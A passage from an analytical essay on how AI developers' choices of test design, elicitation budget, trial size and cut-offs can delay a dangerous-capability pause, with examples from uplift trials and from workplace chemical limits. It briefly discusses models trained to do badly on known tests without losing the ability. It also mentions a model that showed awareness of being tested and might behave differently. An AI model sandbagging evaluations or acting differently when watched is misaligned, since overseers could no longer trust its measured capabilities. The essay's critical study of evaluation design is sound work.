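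The gain to the developer depends on how much risk the authority tolerates. If *p* is the share of dangerous models and *t* is the highest probability of danger the authority accepts, the developer's best test halts a share (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*) of models. Suppose 30% of models are dangerous. With a limit of 1%, the test halts 29.3% of models and lets through 7 dangerous ones for every 1,000 tested. With a limit of 20%, it halts 12.5%. With a limit of 30%, the authority would let every model proceed without a test, and the developer would have no reason to offer one. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce how much information passes between them. If the burden of proof is on the authority to establish danger before it can halt a model, the developer does best with a test that reveals nothing.

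All this assumes that the authority knows what share of models are dangerous, and nobody knows that for frontier AI. Suppose the authority believes the share is 20% when it is really 30%. The developer can then use a test that clears 44% of dangerous models. The authority calculates that 10% of cleared models are dangerous, but the true figure is 16%. So a developer that supplies both the test and the data behind the authority's starting estimate can reduce halts through the design of the test and by lowering that estimate.

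### Stopping when the evidence looks good

A developer that controls when testing stops can get the same result without designing a weak test. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for evidence step by step and publishes all of it, while an evaluator decides whether to approve the product. If the company can choose when to submit its single application, it stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval. It gives up only when success looks too unlikely to justify the cost of more testing.

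In the example with dangerous models, suppose that testing costs nothing and takes no time. The developer keeps going until the probability of danger either falls to 10%, when it applies for clearance, or reaches 100%. On average, honest evidence can't move a correct belief up or down, so the two outcomes must average out to the original 30%. If *a* is the share of models that reach 10%:

0.1*a* + 1 × (1 − *a*) = 0.3

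This gives *a* = 77.8%, so the authority halts 22.2% of models, as before. But here every test is unbiased, so an inspector who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

Henry and Ottaviani compare this with two stronger kinds of evaluator. The first can keep demanding more evidence but can't commit to a standard in advance. It demands a lot because the company pays for the research, so the company gives up earlier on products that might have turned out well. The second announces a fixed standard before research starts. If research is free and immediate, this evaluator gets full information and makes no mistakes, so in our example halts return to 30%.

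American drug regulation developed in roughly this order. In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to sell a drug, and doctors and patients judged it on whatever evidence there was. After a toxic solvent in one medicine killed about 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before marketing, and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to ask for more. Amendments in 1962 led towards the present system, in which the agency can set the standard of proof before trials begin. The EU's code of practice for AI also requires criteria to be set in advance, but the company writes them.

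Costs and delays largely overturn the ranking, however. An evaluator that doesn't pay for research can set such a demanding standard that companies abandon good products, and society may then do better by letting the company decide when to apply for approval. This is a serious argument against very expensive tests for AI models. But Henry and Ottaviani measure the benefit to society by adding the company's gains to the evaluator's, so the conclusion depends on how the harm from a wrong approval compares with the loss from a wrong rejection. If a wrong approval could lead to a pandemic, the case for leaving the decision to the company is much weaker than for an ordinary drug.

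### Easy tests and minimum standards

A developer may also be able to hide a bad result. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who privately chooses a test for a product of unknown quality. Any test may fail to produce a usable result, so a seller with a bad result can pretend the test produced none. Buyers learn which test he chose only if he discloses the result. An AI company could similarly call an unwelcome result from an uplift trial inconclusive.

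Buyers allow for hidden failures when they see no result, so on average they aren't fooled. But the seller wants to disclose any quality above what buyers assume of sellers who disclose nothing, so he chooses a test with its pass mark at that level. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a quarter of tests produce nothing usable. In the model, the seller then sets the pass mark at 33. Prices would reflect quality most accurately with a pass mark of about 58, halfway between the average value of products that pass and that of products with no disclosed result. A regulator can improve the information in the market by forbidding tests with a pass mark below this. When testing is costly, a suitable minimum pass mark also reduces total spending on tests, because fewer sellers take them.

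This result applies more directly to a voluntary safety certificate than to a halt, because it assumes that prices respond gradually to quality, whereas a model is either halted or not. There is an exception when sellers already know something about their product before choosing a test, because those with good news can set themselves apart by choosing a harder one. A developer confident in its model's safety might volunteer for a strict test, and outsiders would then have reason to suspect companies that didn't.

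*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts that AI for a particular field. In the model, a weak safety minimum imposed only on the specialist makes the final product less safe than no regulation would. The developer can spend less on safety because it knows the specialist will have to bring the product up to the minimum. Regulating only the developer slightly improves safety. This supports applying a pause threshold to frontier developers and not only to the companies that build products with their models.

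### When the developer can fake the input

So far, the test has measured the real model, but a developer might train its model to do badly on a known test without removing the underlying ability. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study this kind of cheating, with carmakers' emissions software as their main example. They ask what test an authority should choose if it can't see the cheating but knows roughly what it costs.

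Perez-Richet and Skreta's answer is to set the official pass mark above the level the authority cares about. Suppose a model's safety margin ranges from −20 to +20, and the authority wants to clear only models above 0. Clearance is worth 1 to the developer, and faking costs 0.1 per point. If the pass mark is 0, the developer of a model at −5 can fake a pass at a cost of 0.5. If the pass mark is 10, faking a pass would cost 1.5, which is more than clearance is worth. A model at +4 is safe enough but also falls short of 10, so its developer fakes the other 6 points at a cost of 0.6. All the safe models pass and all the unsafe ones fail, although some of the safe ones cheated. They call this "productive falsification".

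The method works less well when faking costs the developer little. If faking costs only a third as much, the pass mark would have to be 30, but the scale stops at 20. With the mark set at 20, a developer whose model is at −1 could fake a pass at a cost of 0.7. The best available test would give that model a 30% chance of clearance without faking, so that its developer gains nothing by faking. This is better than clearing the model every time, but an authority would find it hard to defend clearing models it knows to be unsafe when the danger is a catastrophe.

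If faking results takes no effort or money, no test of this kind provides useful information unless the authority can detect the cheating. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when faking is easy. For a pause threshold, this is a reason to keep some test questions secret and to let outsiders examine how a company trained its model, because these measures make cheating more difficult or more likely to be detected.

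### How late a lenient standard triggers a halt

Because AI models keep improving, a lenient test may only postpone a halt. The length of the postponement depends on how far the standard understates the capability and how fast the capability grows. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months, so that it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. If the standard understates the capability by a factor *k*, the measured value reaches the threshold only when the true value is *k* times as high. The delay is the time the capability needs to grow by that factor:

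2^(*m*/*d*) = *k*, so *m* = *d* × log₂(*k*)

The term log₂(*k*) is the number of doublings in *k*. If the capability doubles every four months, a standard that understates it by a factor of two triggers the halt four months late, and understating it by a factor of four delays the halt by eight months.

The four-month figure comes from METR's work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, and METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the idea to different tasks, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. A doubling time of 4.8 months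 would make the two delays 4.8 and 9.6 months.

Even choices with no commercial motive can produce an error of this size. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. With a four-month doubling time, a standard that ignored those failures would trigger a halt about 1.4 to 2.2 months late. If the recorded human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months at the same doubling time. A developer that wanted a later threshold could therefore argue for one defensible method over another. Experiments would be needed to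 show how much elicitation changes the results for dangerous capabilities.

The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an eight-month delay would give developers of open models time to pass the true threshold before the standard showed that any model had, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

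The formula depends on steady growth, and growth may not be steady. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that halved the doubling time from four months to two, a fourfold understatement would delay the halt by four months instead of eight, but the model would still be four times past the threshold when the halt came. The delay in months is therefore a poor guide to the danger when progress is speeding up.

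Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Understating the time horizon by the same factor could therefore cause a short delay in triggering a pause at one level and a long delay at another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which leaves more room for error in the standard.

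A doubling model doesn't suit some measures, such as the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure, which can't double indefinitely. If that share rises by two percentage points a month from the baseline and the threshold is a 10-point rise, a standard that registers half the true rise triggers a halt five months late, and one that registers a quarter triggers it 15 months late.

### Which assumptions reverse the result

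The next table returns to the 1,000 models, of which 300 are dangerous, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Models halted | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Authority knows the test's design | 222 | 78 |
| Authority wrongly believes the test is perfect | 0 | 300 |
| Authority accepts only tests that catch 95% of dangerous models | 285 | 15 |
| A rival runs a perfect test on every cleared model | 300 | 0 |
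| Clearing a dangerous model costs its developer less than it earns | 222 | 78 |
| Clearing a dangerous model costs its developer more than it earns | 300 | 0 |

Knowing the test's design protects the authority from the worst case but doesn't reverse the result, because the original example already assumes that knowledge. An authority that trusted any test blindly would clear every model, at least until it noticed that none ever failed. To get close to 300 halts, the authority must be able to reject a test that misses too many dangerous models, and must announce that it will do so before the developer designs the test. Checking that a test catches 95% of dangerous models is difficult because it requires a set of models already known to be dangerous.

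The authority may also see less than the example assumes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the power to withhold results doesn't help the designer if the authority knows which test took place and can verify whatever the designer discloses, because the authority can assume that withheld results are unfavorable. That inference is harder when the designer has an innocent reason to withhold them, and Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers.

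Having several developers doesn't help if each tests only its own models, because each has the same incentive. The result reverses if a rival can test a developer's models and report what it finds, since the rival may profit when a competitor has to halt. But the rival may prefer a lenient test if its own next model will have to take it. Companies that write one standard together, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do, act more like a single designer than like competitors checking each other.

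In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, competing certifiers set a lower pass mark than a single fee-maximising certifier would, though more sellers take their tests. Competition among developers can be useful if the regulator designs the contest. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes an all-pay auction, in which every developer bears the cost of its bid whether or not it wins. Developers submit their models to the regulator, and the winners receive a premium on top of what they earn from deployment. The regulator would still need a trustworthy way to compare the models, which leaves open who should design that test.

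Liability reverses the result only if it is large enough. Suppose releasing a model earns its developer $2 billion, and a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. If the developer had to pay for all of the damage, its expected loss would be $5 billion and it would want a perfect test. But if it would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its expected loss would be only $1 billion and it would prefer the lenient test. A law that treated compliance with the standard as a defence in court would remove even that loss. Real models differ in how dangerous they are, so moderate liability could still persuade a developer to halt the most dangerous ones.

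A developer that fears an accident makes a similar calculation, but bankruptcy doesn't limit what its executives and staff could lose in a catastrophe. Their fear could lead the developer to choose a strict test over a lenient one, but only if they believe the danger is real. Even then, the developer may choose the lenient test if it expects rivals to go ahead anyway. If the rule halted every developer, the same fear would be a reason to want a strict test.

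## Experiments on how test design changes a model's measured danger

The formal models assume that whoever designs a test can make a dangerous model look safer than a better test would. Researchers study how much a real result can change by keeping the model the same and changing the test. Most of their experiments vary elicitation, for instance by giving the model more computing power or better tools. Trials with human participants also require choosing who takes part, what they do and which group serves as the comparison.

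### Computing budgets and tools

A model works through a hard task by producing text, which is counted in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Testers limit the number of tokens, and a model that reaches the limit fails the task even if it would have solved it with more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mainly at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much the limit matters. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI higher token limits than usual on five public tests, with ten runs at each task.

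| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

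Scores at the usual budget were about 12 points lower than at larger budgets on two of the tests and almost the same on the other three. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain from a larger budget varied widely between models. Newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets, so a standard with a fixed small budget could understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last.

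A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and whether it learns after each one if it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the results of McFadyen and colleagues imply that about 24% of first answers were right. When the models could keep answering and learned each time whether they were right, they eventually solved about 50% of the questions. When they could keep answering without this feedback, at least one of their answers was right on about 33% of the questions. Which setup is realistic depends on the danger being tested. A hacker usually sees at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone following a biological protocol may not find out for weeks.

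Tools can make an even larger difference. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and lets it work in repeated steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on a set of programming problems with a simple scaffold. The same model scored 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. Part of the gap exists because the best scaffolds often include instructions written for that particular test, but an attacker can also tailor tools to a target.

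These are mostly tests of general ability. AISI's cybersecurity tests are closer to what a pause threshold would measure, and their results also depend on the token budget. AISI found that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. It reported that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so testers had no obvious point at which to stop raising the budget.

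There is always some way to improve a model's performance, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the appropriate amount of elicitation effort "an open question". Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises testers to match what relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. This is sensible, but it makes the test depend on a guess about attackers. A developer that assumes a lone amateur will test with less effort than one that assumes a well-funded group, and both can say they followed the advice.

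Evaluators can have non-commercial reasons for setting a low token budget. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons on cyber tasks, because without the limit they succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. AISI says the cap "understates what models can do" but accepts this to get results it can compare across models. A regulator that used these estimates to set a pause threshold would also be understating what models can do.

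### One budget, converted into months

AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and used it to test seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

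Suppose the full 59% increase applied to Opus 4.6. It would complete 15.6 steps with the larger budget instead of 9.8. If a law set the pause threshold at 15.6 steps, a standard that specified the larger budget would trigger a pause in February 2026. A standard that specified the smaller budget would trigger one only when a later model completed 15.6 steps on 10 million tokens.

The delay depends on how progress continues. Models gained 8.1 steps in 18 months, or 0.45 a month, and at that pace they would take about 13 months to gain the missing 5.8 steps. If the number of steps instead kept growing by a constant percentage, it would double about every seven months, and the delay formula gives about five months. The budget set in a test protocol could therefore postpone a halt by about five to 13 months, or less where the gain from a larger budget is smaller than 59%.

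The delay can also grow over time. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that AISI found cyber time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days with a lower budget. At the midpoints of those ranges, a threshold three doublings away would be reached after 135 days at the higher budget and 237 days at the lower one, even if both measurements started from the same point.

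### Anthropic's virology trial

Uplift trials involve people, which makes them more realistic but also adds more ways to set up the test. In April 2026, Anthropic described one in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic ran the trial on its own model and chose the cut-off.

The participants were biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours, spread over three days, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures per protocol.

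The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, with two in its best protocol, and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. To reach Anthropic's cut-off, the average participant would have had to do better than the best participant did. For a model that might help many people, the best result is arguably more important than the average, since one working protocol is enough for an attack.

The same trial would count as a warning under a rule based on whether the model clearly helped. Anthropic instead asked whether the help produced a nearly complete protocol, and it did not. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card, gives average scores on the full marking scheme of 0.27 for the internet-only group and 0.68 for runs in which the model worked without a human participant.

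Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long automated virology tasks, exceeding Anthropic's cut-off of 0.80 on both. In June, Anthropic reported that the newer Mythos 5 had scored 0.77 on the first task. Its answers were typically shorter and often left out small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not take this as a sign of lower ability. But a halt rule that applied the 0.80 cut-off to that task alone would have stopped the older model and let the newer one through, even though Anthropic judged the newer one significantly more capable overall.

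Some tests have no cut-off, and until one is set, no score on them could trigger a halt. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation that measured how much laboratory work its model could carry out alone. OpenAI called the test exploratory and said it did not yet have "an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift. A new test may need a few trial runs before anyone can set a sensible limit.

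### Active Site's trial with novices

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory gave a much less alarming result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in summer 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

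Participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The trial had no cut-off for dangerous uplift. The researchers tested only whether the AI group's success rate was significantly higher, and it wasn't.

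The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped pay for the study, together with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, and staff from six developers helped with the design. Hong and colleagues say they consulted the funders about parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered the main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. These precautions make it hard for a funder to distort the result afterwards, but they do less to prevent influence over the choice of participants, tasks and models before the trial starts.

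### Participants, tasks and comparison groups

Active Site's participants got four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. In one exercise with Mythos 5, Anthropic instead paired six biologists with experts in using AI models and asked each pair to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs did better than every specialist pair, and Anthropic called this the strongest single sign that the model might be near its higher biological threshold.

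The exercise was tiny and involved no laboratory work, so it doesn't contradict Active Site's result. But Anthropic also observed that the model's scientific performance "rapidly diminished" when users steered it badly. If a standard specifies untrained novices, the measured danger will therefore tend to be lower than if it pairs each participant with an expert user. Novices are the right choice if the threshold concerns amateurs acting alone, but even amateurs may have months to practise.

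The choice of task can affect a model's measured danger as much as the choice of participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and solved coding problems at a computer. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology test, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. A written test would have shown a large effect where Active Site's main measure showed none. The participants and models also differed between the two studies, so the task may not explain the entire gap.

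Even within Active Site's trial, the result depends on how success is measured and which participants are counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were each reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, which leaves out those who dropped out, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant.

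The researchers also had to decide how much virus a participant must produce to succeed. After the study, they cut the required amount to a fifth because the materials they had supplied made the original amount too hard to produce. They did so before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so they could not have been aiming for a particular result. A developer writing a standard could defend either amount, and the stricter requirement would make success rarer in both groups.

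The novices may have failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. This suggested that lack of laboratory skill was the main obstacle. But many had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29, the success rate in the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

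Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A standard that accepted such a trial as evidence about the next model would rely on errors that model might not make.

The choice of comparison group also affects the result. Active Site blocked AI tools for its internet group, including the summaries that search engines now show, so its trial measured all the help the models gave, not just their improvement over older models. Anthropic's virology trial hints at how much this choice can matter. Participants with Mythos Preview did better on average than those with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic described only the improvement over the internet-only group as significant.

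Even in tests without human participants, the choice of task can greatly change the result. METR (2026) reports that models' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which they operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. If the same threshold applied to both, and both horizons doubled every four months, choosing the visual tasks would delay a halt by at least 21 months. But the two kinds of task measure different abilities, and a standard should use the kind more closely related to the danger.

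Choices made in the analysis, after testing is over, can also change a result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that a technical setting in its curve-fitting tended to shorten the estimated time horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. The setting also generally lowered the horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time. Few readers of a standard would notice such a setting, but it would have made a threshold based on 80% success trigger later.

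### What "no significant difference" can hide

Researchers use a significance test to check whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce if the model had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A result that isn't significant can mean that the model doesn't help, or that the trial was too small to tell.

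Take a trial with 75 people in each group, about the size of Active Site's. Suppose that 6% of novices would succeed without a model and 12% with it, so the model doubles the rate. On average, 4.5 people succeed in one group and 9 in the other. The measured difference will vary around the true 6 points from trial to trial, with a standard error (its typical deviation) of:

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 75 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 75) = 0.0465, or 4.65 points

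To be significant in a standard two-sided test, the measured difference must reach about 1.96 times the standard error, or 9.1 points. The true difference is only 6 points, so the trial detects the doubling only when the measured difference is at least 3.1 points too high by chance, which happens about a quarter of the time. To detect the doubling 80% of the time, the trial would need about 360 people in each group.

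One possible standard passes a model unless the trial finds a significant rise, while a second passes it only if the trial's 95% confidence interval rules out a rise of 6 points or more. The table shows how many of 100 models would pass under each standard.

| True effect of the model | First standard | Second standard |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles success, from 6% to 12% | about 75 | about 3 |
| No effect, success stays at 6% | about 98 | about 35 |

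Both standards use the same trial and the same definition of unacceptable help. Three-quarters of the dangerous models pass under the first standard. Nearly all of them fail under the second, but so do about two-thirds of the harmless ones, because a small trial can rarely prove that a model is harmless. The second standard would therefore give a developer a reason to pay for a larger trial, while under the first, a larger trial can only make it more likely that a dangerous model gets caught.

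Active Site's result would pass the first standard. The ratio of the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a doubling. The models would therefore fail a standard that required proof of less than a doubling, but pass one that required proof of less than a threefold rise.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calculating that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This is higher than a quarter mainly because they used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had also expected much higher rates than the trial found, so the low power looks like an honest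 misjudgement of how hard the tasks were. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could deliberately lower a trial's power by choosing a task that almost nobody completes.

Small trials can still detect a difference. Anthropic's virology trial found a significant one with only 18 people in the two groups it compared. The effect was large, and the trial used graded scores, which carry more information than a pass or fail. A standard could therefore make small trials more informative by requiring them to measure progress as well as completion.

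### When developers test harder than outsiders can

Developers are often better placed than outside testers to measure how dangerous a model can be, because they can remove its safeguards, give it better tools and spend heavily on computing. Outside testers often depend on whatever access a company grants. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran automated biology tests on several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score. It also studied the model's failures and rewrote prompts to overcome them. These practices tend to raise the measured danger, which counts against the suspicion that developers test weakly to get low scores.

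Anthropic has also applied stricter safeguards without proof that a model needed them. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its policy guarded against, so it released the model under the stricter protections. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would place Mythos 5 above its lower biological threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". Like the second standard in the table, this default requires the developer to show that a model is safe.

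This is evidence that developers don't always read uncertain results in their own favour. But in both cases caution led only to safeguards, and Anthropic could still release the models. A company would lose far more by being cautious if the same uncertain result required it to stop training.

*Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a July 2025 comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, listed a trial only for Anthropic. Participants in that trial, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic says it compared them with people using the internet because the internet is the most accessible alternative to a model.

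Outsiders have also found possible gaps in Anthropic's more recent work. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the company that the model probably did not reach the higher biological threshold. But its reviewers estimate that human experts had two to ten times the model's resources in one RNA sequence design test, and they recommend a larger computing budget. They also object that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical risks. More effort may not solve every problem, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed elevated awareness of being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

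These experiments show that a developer could weaken a test to stay below a threshold through choices that are each scientifically defensible, though none shows a developer doing so. To prove that a company had done it, a critic would need to know which versions of the test it tried, the result of each, and when it set the cut-off. Active Site publicly registered its main measure before the trial began, so outsiders can check part of that history. For a developer's internal tests, most of the record stays within the company.

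## Measured effects in other industries: workplace chemicals, cigarettes, cars and banks

Evidence of the kind that AI developers keep in their own files eventually became public in four older industries. American lawsuits made tobacco companies' letters public, and two researchers found the correspondence behind limits on workplace chemicals. The EU published the tolerance it gave diesel cars in a regulation, and economists used German loan records to compare banks' forecasts with actual defaults. The evidence shows roughly how far a threshold moved in each case, and sometimes who moved it.

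Each case concerns a different part of a rule: the cut-off for chemicals, the test procedure for cigarettes, the tolerance for cars and the choice of who does the measuring for banks. Workers fell ill, smokers inhaled tar and borrowers defaulted in large numbers, so people could compare the rule with the harm afterwards. What we can learn from these cases about a pause threshold is limited, because a threshold meant to prevent a catastrophe has no such series of small failures to compare it with.

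### Workplace chemicals: a cut-off close to existing practice

A committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has issued limits on chemicals in workplace air since 1946. Despite its name, the ACGIH is a voluntary organisation with no formal ties to the US government. The limits, called Threshold Limit Values, are supposed to be concentrations that nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* still defines them this way and adds that the protection should last a working lifetime.

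Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, and in 1971 the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted nearly all of the ACGIH's 1968 list of limits as binding federal standards. Several other countries, including West Germany, Britain and Japan, based their own limits on the ACGIH's. The committee that set the limits had a budget of about $30,000 a year in the 1980s and spent most of it on travel to meetings.

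In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) reviewed the committee's published justifications for nearly 600 substances. For 104 of them, more than one in six, the committee had relied heavily or entirely on unpublished information from companies, and for 15 of those it had no other information. Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of far less than half of this material, partly because some had reached the committee by telephone. Many of the entries were only a sentence or two long. For the solvent butyl lactate, British Petroleum had reported in 1972 that 7 parts per million (ppm) "was not found to be objectionable or injurious". Castleman and Ziem had to judge whether company information had been important, and they accept that other reviewers would have produced a slightly different list.

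Companies influenced the committee's limits without dominating the committee, because the voting members saw the evidence largely as company employees had written it up. The committee listed the companies' representatives as consultants, and the ACGIH said that they did not officially vote. But between 1972 and 1976 the committee gave these consultants the main responsibility for documenting limits on their own employers' products. Theodore Torkelson of Dow Chemical handled vinyl chloride, which Dow made on a large scale. James Morgan of DuPont handled dimethyl sulfate, a carcinogen in animals of which DuPont was the only American manufacturer. The limit the committee set for dimethyl sulfate in 1977 was ten times as high as the one Germany had adopted in 1971.

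#### Two limits and the companies behind them

Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, shows how much these contacts could affect a cut-off. The limit was 500 ppm in the early 1960s. In 1961 Torkelson published animal tests showing effects at 100 ppm, and he and his co-workers recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The committee proposed adopting it. In early 1966 its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, who told him that industrial experience suggested 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson himself advised waiting for more experience, and the committee postponed the change.

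So OSHA made 500 ppm the legal limit. In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that animals had developed similar tumours at 50 ppm. OSHA cut its limit to 1 ppm later that year. The industry met the new limit and soon resumed its growth, which suggests the companies could have operated under a much lower limit all along. The ACGIH committee lowered its own figure to 5 ppm only in 1977.

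The committee could also act quickly when a company's information supported a higher limit. At the start of 1968 it was considering lower limits for two lead compounds that refiners added to petrol. On 1 April a DuPont employee told the chairman, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed to more than the limit had close to normal amounts of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and decided instead to raise one limit by a third and double the other.

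A less sinister explanation for some of this is that hardly anyone outside industry had data on exposed workers, so a committee could either use what companies offered or set no limit. Stokinger spent years asking companies for more data, and in 1969 he called the chemical industry's contribution on new substances "pathetic".

A letter from one of its members gives reason to doubt that explanation fits every case. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official, wrote when he retired in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants". A company can have good reasons to run its plants below the official limit, such as leaving a margin. But the internal levels were evidence of what the companies thought safe and achievable, and the companies generally didn't publish them.

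#### Comparing the limits with the harm

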